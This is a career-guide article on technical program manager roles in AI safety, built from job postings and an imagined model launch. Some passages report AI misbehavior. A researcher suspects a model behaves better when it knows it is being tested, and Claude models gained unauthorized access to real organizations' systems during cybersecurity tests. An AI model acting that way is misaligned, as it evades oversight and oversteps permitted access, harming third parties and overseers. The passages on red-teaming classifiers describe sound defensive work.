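# Technical program manager roles as a career path in AI safety

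## What is a technical program manager, and which AI safety jobs carry the title?

A technical program manager (TPM) plans and coordinates technical work across several teams and sees it through, usually without managing the people who do it. A program is a set of related projects with one goal, such as getting a new AI model's protections against misuse ready for its release. The job is common at large software companies. AI developers and a few nonprofits now also hire TPMs for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against people's intentions.

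Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks with a new filter that blocks questions about making biological weapons. The team building the filter can't finish it without knowing how much computing power it may use. The infrastructure team won't set that limit until someone shows that the filter justifies the computing power. The testing team could show this, but it is waiting for a finished filter. Each team is waiting for another, so the work has stalled. A TPM notices this and gets the teams moving again. She might persuade the infrastructure team to set a provisional limit by Tuesday, arrange for a rough filter by Friday and book the testers for Monday, then check on Tuesday that the limit has been set. She doesn't need to produce research to do this, but she does need to understand the systems well enough to judge whether a provisional limit is good enough to build on.

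A TPM usually has no authority to order the work she coordinates. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Launches* (2026), a general job of bringing models and products to release, asks for an "ability to influence without authority". Google DeepMind's *Technical Program Manager, Safety, Alignment and Collaboration, DeepMind* (2026) similarly asks for someone who can "ensure alignment without direct authority", where "alignment" means agreement, not AI alignment. The person who takes Google DeepMind's *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* manages a team of other TPMs, but still has to persuade the researchers and engineers.

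### Neighboring jobs

A product manager decides what to build and for whom, and a TPM gets it built across teams. FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research institute, warns in its *Technical Program Manager* (2026) listing that the job is a poor fit for anyone who wants to run a product roadmap. Anthropic advertises a separate *Product Manager, Safeguards* role. The two roles can still overlap. In *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards*, OpenAI says it wants "product judgment" and expects its TPMs to help shape technical roadmaps.

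A research manager supports or supervises researchers. At an AI company, this usually means managing staff. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, for example, looks after careers, performance and hiring on a team whose technical lead has the main say over research direction. At a fellowship, a research manager more often coaches participants.

A chief of staff works for one leader and does whatever that leader needs. Google DeepMind's *Senior Program Manager, Safety, Alignment, and Collaboration, DeepMind* role is close to this, since it involves supporting the vice president for safety and alignment.

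A research engineer does the technical work. FAR.AI's *Research Engineer* describes implementing machine-learning algorithms, running experiments and analyzing the results. Most TPMs do none of this, but AE Studio's *AI Alignment TPM* calls for someone who will "dive in when needed" and test ideas or prototypes. AE Studio is a machine-learning consultancy that spends its profits on alignment research.

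### Some terms

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. The relevant ones here are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Alignment is the work of making AI models reliably do what people intend.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Safeguards are the technical and human measures that prevent or detect misuse once people are using a model. One common safeguard is a classifier, a model that flags or blocks harmful requests or outputs. OpenAI uses "safeguards" more broadly, to include evaluations as well as monitoring, enforcement and human review.

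The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's published policy on which tests and protections its models need as they grow more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 version defined capability levels, attached required protections to each, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. The policy's main parts now include a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules for outside review of the reports. The need to keep all of this work on schedule is one reason the jobs below exist.

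### Four kinds of safety job

Most of what outsiders can learn about these jobs comes from job postings, which show what an employer wants rather than how the job turns out. OpenAI warns that focus and scope will vary by opening and level, and Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards (Infrastructure & Evals)* includes the company's usual encouragement to apply without meeting every qualification. The listed requirements are therefore better evidence of whom an employer has in mind than of whom it hires.

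The safety jobs that employers advertised in 2026 fall roughly into four kinds. The employers do not use these categories, and some jobs fit two of them.

**Running safety commitments.** This person makes sure the company does what it has publicly promised to do before and after releasing a model. The clearest example is Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* has a similar job, running the safety review process for new models and products. Neither title includes "technical", but Anthropic once advertised its job as *Technical Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* and placed it in its central TPM group. Anthropic also hires a TPM for security, whose programs help the company meet its commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

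**Safeguards and launches.** These TPMs make sure protections are in place and working when a model launches. OpenAI has two such jobs: the safeguards job and *Technical Program Manager, Safety Systems Engineering*, which centers on integrating safety research and protections into ChatGPT and the company's interface for developers. Anthropic has divided the work between two jobs. *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* covers model launches, while the infrastructure and evaluations job, posted in February 2026, is mostly about keeping the classifiers and monitoring systems running between launches.

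**Support for research teams.** The TPM builds the processes, plans and tools that let researchers spend their time on research. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Research* (2026) is the broadest example, and safety is only part of the job, since the TPM may also plan computing resources for training runs. FAR.AI's TPMs support only safety research. AE Studio's TPM supports research too, but also works with clients and funders. Both Google DeepMind jobs combine research support with work on the Gemini product, because they are in the group responsible for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations* overlaps with launch work, because the TPM follows evaluations from early model development through to release.

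**Special projects for alignment teams.** This is the least defined of the four. Anthropic's *Technical Program Management, Alignment*, posted in April 2026, involves owning three or four projects at a time that don't naturally belong elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* is nearly the same job, with two to four projects, some of which OpenAI warns will be "small, practical, or unglamorous".

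| Employer | Title | Date | Kind | Experience and background asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 | Safety commitments | 8+ years running high-stakes compliance or governance programs; able to read a technical evaluation report |
| OpenAI | Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards | Open in November 2026 | Safeguards and launches | No number of years; strong record with technical programs; judgment about areas such as distributed systems, cloud or production machine learning |
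| Anthropic | Technical Program Manager, Safeguards (Infrastructure & Evals) | February 2026 | Safeguards and launches | No number of years; solid TPM experience, particularly in operations or infrastructure; no coding |
| Anthropic | Technical Program Manager, Research | April 2026, updated November 30 | Research support | ML research or engineering background; several years building technical programs from scratch |
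| Google DeepMind | Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety | Applications closed March 6, 2026 | Research support | 8+ years leading large, complex programs; management experience; good understanding of large language models |
| Google DeepMind | Technical Program Manager, Safety, Alignment and Collaboration | May 2026 | Research support | 8 years of program management; technical degree or equivalent practical experience |
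| FAR.AI | Technical Program Manager | July 2026 | Research support | 4+ years building technical programs; background in ML, software or another scientific field |
| AE Studio | AI Alignment TPM | March 2026 | Research support | No number of years; working knowledge of ML; has managed complex technical projects or teams |
| Anthropic | Technical Program Management, Alignment | April 2026 | Special projects | 5+ years as chief of staff or in program management, operations or similar work |
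| OpenAI | Research Program Manager, Alignment | Undated | Special projects | 4+ years in program management, operations, chief-of-staff work, partnerships, recruiting or similar |

### How far the backgrounds differ

Technical program managers (TPMs) come from very different backgrounds. For its research TPM job, Anthropic wants someone from machine-learning research or engineering who can reason in depth about model architecture and training infrastructure. For its alignment TPM job, first posted in the same month, it would accept five years at a consultancy or startup, and it lists experience with researchers and familiarity with AI safety only as extras. Not every TPM at a lab was once an engineer, so a former operations lead who doesn't fit the research posting may still suit other jobs with the same title.

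Google DeepMind screens by years of experience, with a minimum of eight in both of its TPM postings. Google DeepMind's *Senior Strategic Portfolio Manager, Frontier Safety, Alignment, and Collaboration, DeepMind* (2026), a program job in the same area, has the same minimum and asks for a bachelor's degree, but not a technical one. None of the ten jobs in the table is entry-level, and the lowest stated minimum is four years, at FAR.AI and on OpenAI's alignment team.

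"Technical" rarely means writing code. Anthropic tells applicants for the safeguards infrastructure job that they need to "follow the technical thread" but don't need to program. FAR.AI doesn't require coding either, but it does require enough knowledge of machine learning to discuss it competently with researchers, and it tells people with no technical background that they are a poor fit.

Titles and requirements also change quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic's listing for *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company wanted a "pragmatic generalist" who could learn about catastrophic risks fast, and it didn't specify years of experience. (In AI safety hiring, a generalist is someone who works in operations, program management or organization-building rather than research.) Six months later, Anthropic asked for eight years of compliance or governance work under the same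 title. The July description includes trackers and board approvals, which suggests that the requirements changed mostly because the job did, and less because Anthropic had changed its mind about who could do it.

AE Studio, by contrast, kept the job but changed its title. Its March 2026 TPM posting and its later *Alignment Research Manager* posting share most of their duties, some in identical words. In November, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Technical Program Manager, AI Alignment* listing still showed both titles. Anyone who searches for this work by title alone will miss some of it.

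### Interpretability

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network, and Anthropic has one of the best-known teams. Anthropic has advertised a job on that team that involves a good deal of project management, but the title was research manager, not TPM. The company wanted two people to work beside the technical leads of two subteams and coach direct reports, and it asked for at least two years of recent management experience. By April 2026, the team had no open research manager positions, according to Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026), though it was still hiring research engineers and scientists.

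As of early December 2026, no posting for an interpretability-only TPM seems to have followed. The general research TPM supports the team instead, since Anthropic includes interpretability in the research organization that this TPM serves. But the areas Anthropic lists for the job are computing resources, evaluations, training environments and "emerging research initiatives", so someone who took it for the interpretability work might see little of it. FAR.AI, by contrast, lists applied interpretability as one of five research agendas for its TPMs.

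## What does a safety TPM do, step by step?

This example follows an imaginary company that starts training a new model in March and wants to release it on June 15. The dates and figures are made up, and no single company employs everyone in the example, but the duties come from job postings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### March and April: training and testing

The model needs examples of safe behavior to learn from, and Google DeepMind's senior safety TPM makes sure this data arrives on time. Some is for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate good answers, and some is for reinforcement learning, where it learns from scores on its own attempts. If the examples of refusing to help with nerve agents arrive two weeks late, the company has to train without them or delay training. The TPM also has to understand the safety evaluations well enough to tell whether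 they measure the problem the researchers are trying to fix.

Training and testing teams compete for computing power, and planning its use is part of Anthropic's research TPM job. Say the team that tests models for cyberattack skills needs a large block of chips in the second week of April, but the training team has already booked them. The TPM can ask whether the testers could use an earlier version of the model, or whether a smaller test would still answer the question. If neither works, she explains the trade-off to the research leaders and recommends an option. She also keeps the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning running, and may have to deal with problems on weekends.

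By late April the company has dozens of evaluations in different states. Some have no scores from older models yet, so nobody can tell whether the new results are an improvement. Anthropic's evaluations TPM tracks them all in one shared record. She also builds dashboards that show scores during training, so that people see a worrying result in April rather than June. She is also responsible for deciding which results are good enough for marketing materials and making sure the published numbers aren't misleading. Much of the job may therefore be comparing the model with its competitors. Anyone who wants the job for the safety work could ask how the time is divided.

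A safety TPM may take on a question that no team owns. Suppose an alignment researcher suspects that the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. On Anthropic's Alignment Special Ops team, a TPM would agree with the researcher on what to measure, find people inside and outside the company to help, and get a result to leadership before the release. This would be one of her three or four projects. Another might be drawing up contracts for outside collaborators or organizing the team's offsite.

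Outsiders may test the model too. OpenAI's now-closed posting for a *Technical Program Manager, Trustworthy AI* covered third-party assessments for major launches. The TPM would find good evaluators and turn their results into recommendations for product and policy teams. In the imagined release, outside testers get access on May 4 and find a way around the safeguards on May 18. The TPM has to get that finding to the right engineers at once, while they still have four weeks to fix it.

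### May: the company's safety commitments

Meanwhile, someone has to work out what the company has promised to do before it releases this model. At Anthropic, this is the RSP program manager's job. The July 2026 job posting describes a continuous cycle of evaluations, reports, reviews and approvals, though some of the posting's wording is older than the current RSP, version 3.4.

| Duty in the July 2026 posting | Rule in version 3.4 |
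|---|---|
| Keep a record of every model and the obligations it triggers | A newly released model needs its own published risk analysis if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public |
| Steer Risk Reports and Capability Reports from evaluations to publication | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. Capability Reports belong to the 2024 version |
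| Collect safeguards, security and other reviews before each launch and confirm that the model meets the applicable standard | Anthropic plans to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now. It no longer sets a fixed list of controls for future levels of capability |
| Track safety goals, evaluation dates and promised public updates | The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public goals, which are not hard commitments |
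| Take policy changes through internal review, Board approval and publication | The Board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect |

Suppose the imagined company follows these rules and published its last Risk Report on March 2. The next one is due by early September, so the June launch doesn't require one. But the new model is much more capable than the company's earlier ones, so the company must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks. The program manager works backward from June 15 to find the latest day the evaluation results can arrive and still leave time to draft and review the analysis.

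Under the policy, Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Reports, and other staff then look for weaknesses. The TPM's job is to get the many pieces together on time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has more than 65 pages on a single threat, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and makes its case in eight main claims. If a late evaluation undermines the first claim, several teams may have to revise their sections.

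On May 20, the security review finds that an internal tool gives too many employees access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Security* covers fixing problems like this, including weighing tighter controls against research speed. The RSP program manager has to make sure the people responsible hear about the problem that day, because if they first heard on June 12, they would have little choice but to delay the launch or accept the risk.

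The Board has a smaller role in approvals than the posting suggests. Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide what it means for development and release. They then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the Board. The Board and the Trust must approve a report only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. The Board must still approve every change to the policy, and Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

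Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report on a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research leaves out so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. It must send the reviewer a nearly complete version within a week of giving the report to the Board and the Trust, and ask for public comments within 30 days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10 because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The review rule applies to reports on particular models, so the declaration probably doesn't trigger a review by itself. A good program manager would notice this question and take it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy.

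The program manager also tracks commitments unrelated to the launch. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the deadline was January 1, 2027, and the company finished on October 6, 2026. After completing an internal report on data retention on March 29, Anthropic also gave itself six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that there wouldn't be one (Anthropic, 2026). It posted an update on May 5, five days before the deadline.

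OpenAI advertises similar work under the title *Technical Program Manager, Strategic Initiatives*. The TPM manages the safety reviews before each launch, keeps tables of risks, and tracks which protections each model and product has. The TPM also shares launch calendars and safety evaluations with Microsoft.

### June: safeguards at launch

Two weeks before the release, most of the remaining work is on the classifiers. Anthropic's safeguards TPM for launches has to get them running on every platform where customers can use the model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists seven such platforms for one new safeguard, including Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. A classifier that works in the company's own app may fail on a cloud provider's servers, where the hardware and release schedule are different.

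Running the classifiers uses chips and takes time. The imagined company expects 10 million requests a day, or about 116 a second on average, and perhaps three times that at the busiest hour. The TPM works with the inference team, which runs the models for customers, to plan for that hour. If the classifiers can't keep up, the company has to make users wait, turn some away, or let some requests through unchecked. She needs someone to choose among these before launch day, because letting requests through unchecked is a safety decision that an engineer shouldn't have to make alone. Even with enough capacity, a classifier can add latency, the delay before the user sees an answer.

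Classifiers also wrongly flag some harmless requests, which are called false positives. Nearly all requests are harmless, so at 10 million requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags about 10,000, and a rate of 0.5% about 50,000. A company might still prefer the higher rate, because a stricter classifier usually catches more attacks. Suppose 100 of the daily requests are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the looser setting catches 80 of them while the stricter one catches 95. The stricter setting stops 15 more attempts a day but wrongly flags 40,000 more requests. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm those 15 attempts could do, and the TPM isn't the right person to judge that alone.

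She does have to get the following settled before June 15:

- **The threshold.** The safeguards researchers say what each setting would miss, and whether they can retrain the classifier in time to reduce the false positives. Whoever is responsible for the risk then picks the setting.
- **What happens to a flagged request.** The product team may want the user to get an answer from a weaker model in place of a refusal. If the company wants people to check the flags, the operations team has to find them. At a minute per request, 10,000 flags would keep about 21 reviewers busy for an eight-hour day, and 50,000 would need about 104.
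- **Exemptions.** False positives are not spread evenly. A vaccine company might run into the classifier all day while most customers never see it. The TPM tracks flag rates by type of customer and manages the process for exempting businesses with a good reason.

In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to catch some harmless requests so that it could release the model safely and quickly, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Queries on some topics went to a weaker model, and the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Anthropic was still blocking some harmless uses to keep a wider safety margin. Three weeks later,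 the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company had again accepted a wider margin, this time temporarily. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organizations doing useful work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Claude Mythos, which is the same model as Fable without its strictest safeguards. Reducing false positives after launch is therefore a normal part of the work, and Anthropic expects the TPM to help researchers decide what to retrain first.

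The TPM also writes the rollback plan, which explains how to undo a change that goes wrong. For an ordinary software feature, this can just mean restoring the previous version. It's harder with a new classifier, because the previous version may not protect against what the new model can do. The plan has to specify whether to take the model down along with the classifier, and who can give the order outside working hours.

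On launch day, she coordinates the safeguards side of the war room, where the teams watch the release together and deal with problems. Someone makes a go/no-go call before each platform goes live. Once the release is stable, she hands monitoring to the engineers who maintain the system and starts on the next launch. OpenAI's safeguards TPMs have similar duties, including making sure everyone knows whom to contact when a sensitive deployment goes wrong.

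### How the RSP job has changed

Anthropic's earliest known posting for the RSP job is dated February 13, with no year. It is probably from 2024, because it describes AI Safety Levels as thresholds of increasing risk, which fits the policy before October 2024.

| | February 13, probably 2024 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Technical Program Manager | Program Manager | Program Manager |
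| Experience | 2+ years | Not specified | 8+ years |
| Salary | $280,000–320,000 | $190,000–285,000 | $190,000–235,000 |
| Typical work | Turning commitments into projects; collecting staff forecasts of AI capabilities for executives and the Board | Gathering information on risks; helping to choose protections and propose policy changes | Tracking obligations; managing reports, reviews and approvals |

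From the first RSP posting to the last, the required experience quadrupled while the middle of the salary range fell by 29%, from $300,000 to $212,500. Anthropic's safeguards, evaluations and security TPM postings all offer $290,000–365,000, more than the RSP job ever did, so the drop does not reflect a general cut in TPM pay. A plausible explanation is that Anthropic now treats the RSP job as compliance work and pays for it on a different scale. The early TPM had to help work out what the policy's commitments meant in practice, but by July 2026 there was an established cycle to run.

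The postings can't prove this. Anthropic may have split one job into several, since its security TPM now handles part of the RSP work, or the openings may have differed in seniority. The salary ranges also leave out equity, which could be worth more than the difference between them. Lower pay doesn't necessarily mean less influence either, and in the July posting Anthropic still calls the job "one of the most consequential program management roles" at the company. But an applicant who wants to help write the policy will find more of that work in the January description than in the July one.

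### Influence without authority

A TPM decides much of how the work proceeds, such as what goes into the shared tracker and when to stop waiting for a team and go to its manager. She usually only makes recommendations about launch dates, classifier thresholds and how much risk the company should accept. The boundary between deciding and recommending is least clear in Anthropic's safeguards posting, which includes making "real-time technical trade-off decisions" and "driving go/no-go calls". Driving a call could mean making it or getting the right executive to make it. The RSP program manager's role is clearer, since she has to bring in the policy's owners when a decision is needed.

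A safety TPM's influence comes largely from what she knows. She may be the only person who has spoken to every team that week, and if she has been right before, engineers will tend to believe her when she says the schedule won't work. Anthropic wants its research TPM to influence senior technical staff "through competence and consistent delivery". She also prepares much of what executives read, and when she writes a one-page memo of options, she chooses which ones to leave out.

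Now suppose that on June 11, four days before the launch, a test shows that the classifier fails under heavy load on one of the two cloud providers and lets a tenth of requests through unchecked. The sales team has already promised customers the date. The TPM can find out how long a repair would take and whether the company could launch on time everywhere else. She can take those options and a recommendation to the launch lead and the policy's owner the same day. She can also decline to mark the safeguards review complete. Anthropic probably has situations like this in mind when it asks the RSP program manager to "hold a line on process while staying pragmatic". She can't stop the executives if they understand the gap and decide to launch anyway.

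How firmly a program manager can insist on safety requirements also depends on what the company has promised. GovAI points out that the rewritten RSP no longer includes the commitment to pause. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Outside those circumstances, she has a stronger argument for requiring a procedure, such as publishing a risk analysis, than for claiming that the policy forbids a launch. The company can still choose to wait. On November 30, 2026, CEO Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

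At Anthropic, a program manager who believes a launch breaks the policy can also report it, anonymously if she likes. At least one of the executives who receive reports must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate promptly and protect her from retaliation. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That could suit a TPM better than a formal complaint, since she will need the same colleagues' cooperation at the next launch.

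## Is the job a high-leverage way to improve AI safety?

Leverage is how much a person's work changes the output of others, compared with what that person could produce directly. People who recommend operations and management jobs in AI safety usually argue from leverage, saying that an organizer who helps ten researchers may do more good than an eleventh researcher would. They mostly write about the field as a whole and rarely about TPMs at frontier labs, so it isn't clear how much of the argument applies to those jobs.

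In January 2026, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* after talking to Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. 80,000 Hours called research management a "substantial bottleneck", since most people drawn to the field would rather do research than manage it. It also said the field neglects support jobs, in which people "multiply the impact of others". By August, it had written in *Scaling organisations making AI go well* that a great operator "can multiply the output of an entire team". Some people who have left research for program work go further, arguing that these jobs often do more good than research.

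Working as a TPM is a high-leverage way to improve AI safety only if TPMs greatly increase other people's output. Good candidates also have to be scarce, because otherwise someone else would do the job nearly as well.

### How much can one person multiply?

Suppose a TPM supports 12 researchers who each work 40 hours a week, and she saves each of them two hours a week of trying to get chips and approvals. (All figures here are invented.) That comes to 24 hours a week, or 0.6 of a researcher. If she had turned the job down, the company would have hired the next-best candidate. Suppose he would have saved each researcher 1.5 hours a week, or 0.45 of a researcher in total. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between the two savings, which is 0.15 of a researcher, or six hours a week.

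That is much less than "multiply" suggests. Even before subtracting what the next-best candidate would have contributed, she raises the team's output by 5%, while a thirteenth researcher would raise it by about 8%. To match that researcher, she would have to save each of the 12 people three hours and 20 minutes a week, or save 20 people two hours each. If she also starts a weekly one-hour meeting that all 12 have to attend, the team loses half of the original gain. A fair comparison would make the same subtraction for the research job, since researchers are also replaceable.

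Preventing occasional long delays may matter more than small weekly savings. If a TPM prevents one delay a quarter that would have stopped the whole team for a week, she saves 12 weeks of work every 13 weeks, equivalent to 0.92 of a full-time researcher. The real figure would be lower because blocked researchers usually find something else to do, but even half of it is close to the total saving from the two hours a week. A TPM who spends most of her time on status updates and misses a late shipment of chips probably has the wrong priorities.

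The most impressive versions of the multiplier argument are about other jobs. 80,000 Hours gives salary policy, hiring policy and good management as examples, and a TPM usually controls none of these. Asya Bergal, who funds AI safety programs at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that if you persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety, you nearly double your own lifetime contribution. That argument suits someone who runs a fellowship, whereas a TPM mostly gets more out of an organization's existing staff.

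### Missed safety checks

The value of preventing missed safety checks depends on how much the TPM lowers the chance of a miss and how much harm a miss could do. Hours saved can't measure this, because skipping a check saves researchers time and would count as a gain. Suppose she cuts the chance of missing an important check from 5% per launch to 2%. Over ten launches, she prevents 0.3 misses on average, so quite possibly none. Most misses would do no harm anyway, because nobody would exploit them. But if one would have let a terrorist group get real help with a pathogen, preventing it could matter far more than all the hours she ever saves.

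Nobody has good numbers for the probabilities or the harm, but published cases show that labs sometimes miss things a coordinator might catch. The cases below all come from Anthropic, which publishes a lot about its own mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the company had disclosed some alarming information it didn't have to, and that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. So these cases don't show that Anthropic is more careless than its competitors.

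In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found several shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, so they could have understated the model's abilities. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. The company judged that none of this created much risk, but concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

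A program manager could have anticipated that the evaluations would be late, but spotting the missing techniques would have required someone who knew how to run evaluations well. Better coordination wouldn't have produced the safety margin, because Anthropic didn't yet have the methods to predict it confidently. Anthropic was probably advertising the RSP job by February of that year, so either it hadn't yet filled the job or the new TPM didn't prevent these lapses.

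A more serious lapse involved the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never saw what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even less sophisticated attackers. A model later searched the conversations for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the model's defenses.

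Making sure classifiers are running is a large part of a safeguards TPM's job, so this case fits the argument for TPMs best. But a TPM preparing a launch would probably work from a list of the platforms customers use, and these contractors weren't customers. She would have found the gap only if she had asked where else people were using the model.

In the third case, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during four cybersecurity tests. A partner had misconfigured the test environment, so the models had internet access even though their instructions described a simulation without it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the incidents. While gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff discovered that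 the search had missed some transcripts, which led them to the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models, including their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A TPM could have insisted that someone confirm the environment was offline before each test, but couldn't have fixed the models' behavior. Part of the company's response looks like ordinary program work, though. Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices, and someone has to track who has agreed and whether they are following them.

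A company can also break a promise without missing a scheduled date. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define warning-sign evaluations for its next level of risk before it trained models at the level below. In 2025, the AI publication Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company's policy described the next level in general terms but didn't include those detailed evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has a defined process for changing the policy and is rigorous about it. A program manager who tracks every commitment should notice when one goes missing, but other people decide whether to restore it.

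No one has tested whether a TPM would have prevented any of these lapses, and it's just as hard to tell whether TPMs deserve credit for successes. For example, Anthropic reached its goal for finding ways around its own classifiers early. It had described the task as a research problem when it set the goal, and it succeeded by building an automated system to do the searching. A program manager may have helped, or the researchers' skill may be enough to explain the result.

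### Are good candidates scarce?

A TPM adds much more when the job is hard to fill. If the company could have hired the next-best candidate immediately, the TPM in the example adds 0.15 of a researcher for as long as she stays, or 0.3 researcher-years over two years. If the job would have stayed empty for the first six months, she adds 0.525 researcher-years over the same two years, because the team would otherwise have had no TPM during those months.

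In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who ran AI safety organizations what sort of people they would be hiring in the coming years, how to gain the necessary skills, and which qualities were hardest to find. *Survey results* (2025) lists four hard-to-find groups: people who would make great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety. TPMs aren't on the list, and 80,000 Hours didn't report how many respondents named each group.

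In an August 2026 article, 80,000 Hours reported that organizations struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs. It relied on two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, but didn't name the grantmaker, describe the respondents or give the questions. The grantmaker's survey doesn't appear to be public. If 80,000 Hours' own survey was the 2025 one, its summary also claims more than the results it published at the time, since only one of the four groups had much to do with operations. Bergal has published results from Coefficient Giving's surveys in 2020 and 2023, but those asked people what had influenced their careers, so they don't show which jobs are hard to fill.

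The jobs 80,000 Hours describes also differ from TPM jobs at frontier labs. It has in mind executives who run an organization's operations, chiefs of staff, and experienced managers of people or programs, often at small organizations. By "programme manager", it means someone who designs and runs events, workshops, publications or fellowships. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers because fewer people want the job. That should encourage someone who hopes to run a fellowship, but it is very weak evidence of how many candidates OpenAI can choose from when it needs a safeguards TPM.

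Other evidence suggests a real shortage, but one that extends beyond TPMs. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently, which would help a TPM but also a researcher or a press officer.

For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Zurek reviewed three years of writing about hiring in the field and interviewed five senior operations professionals. Many generalist jobs seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Zurek warns that this is anecdotal, and that much of the writing about the talent shortage traces back to a few sources, especially Kidd and MATS. 80,000 Hours also drew on Kidd in January, so some of the apparent agreement may be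 people repeating the same observations.

Employers may be causing part of the shortage. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* agreed that the field seems to be wasting a lot of talent, and suggested that applicants might collectively spend thousands of hours applying for a single job. If organizations are rejecting people who could do the work, one more good applicant helps less than the shortage would lead you to expect.

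### Objections and replies

Frontier labs can recruit from a much larger pool than small nonprofits can. Many people at large software companies have run complicated launches, and Anthropic can offer them high salaries. Labs also don't always require the AI safety knowledge that nonprofits struggle to find. Familiarity with AI safety is optional in Anthropic's alignment TPM posting, for example.

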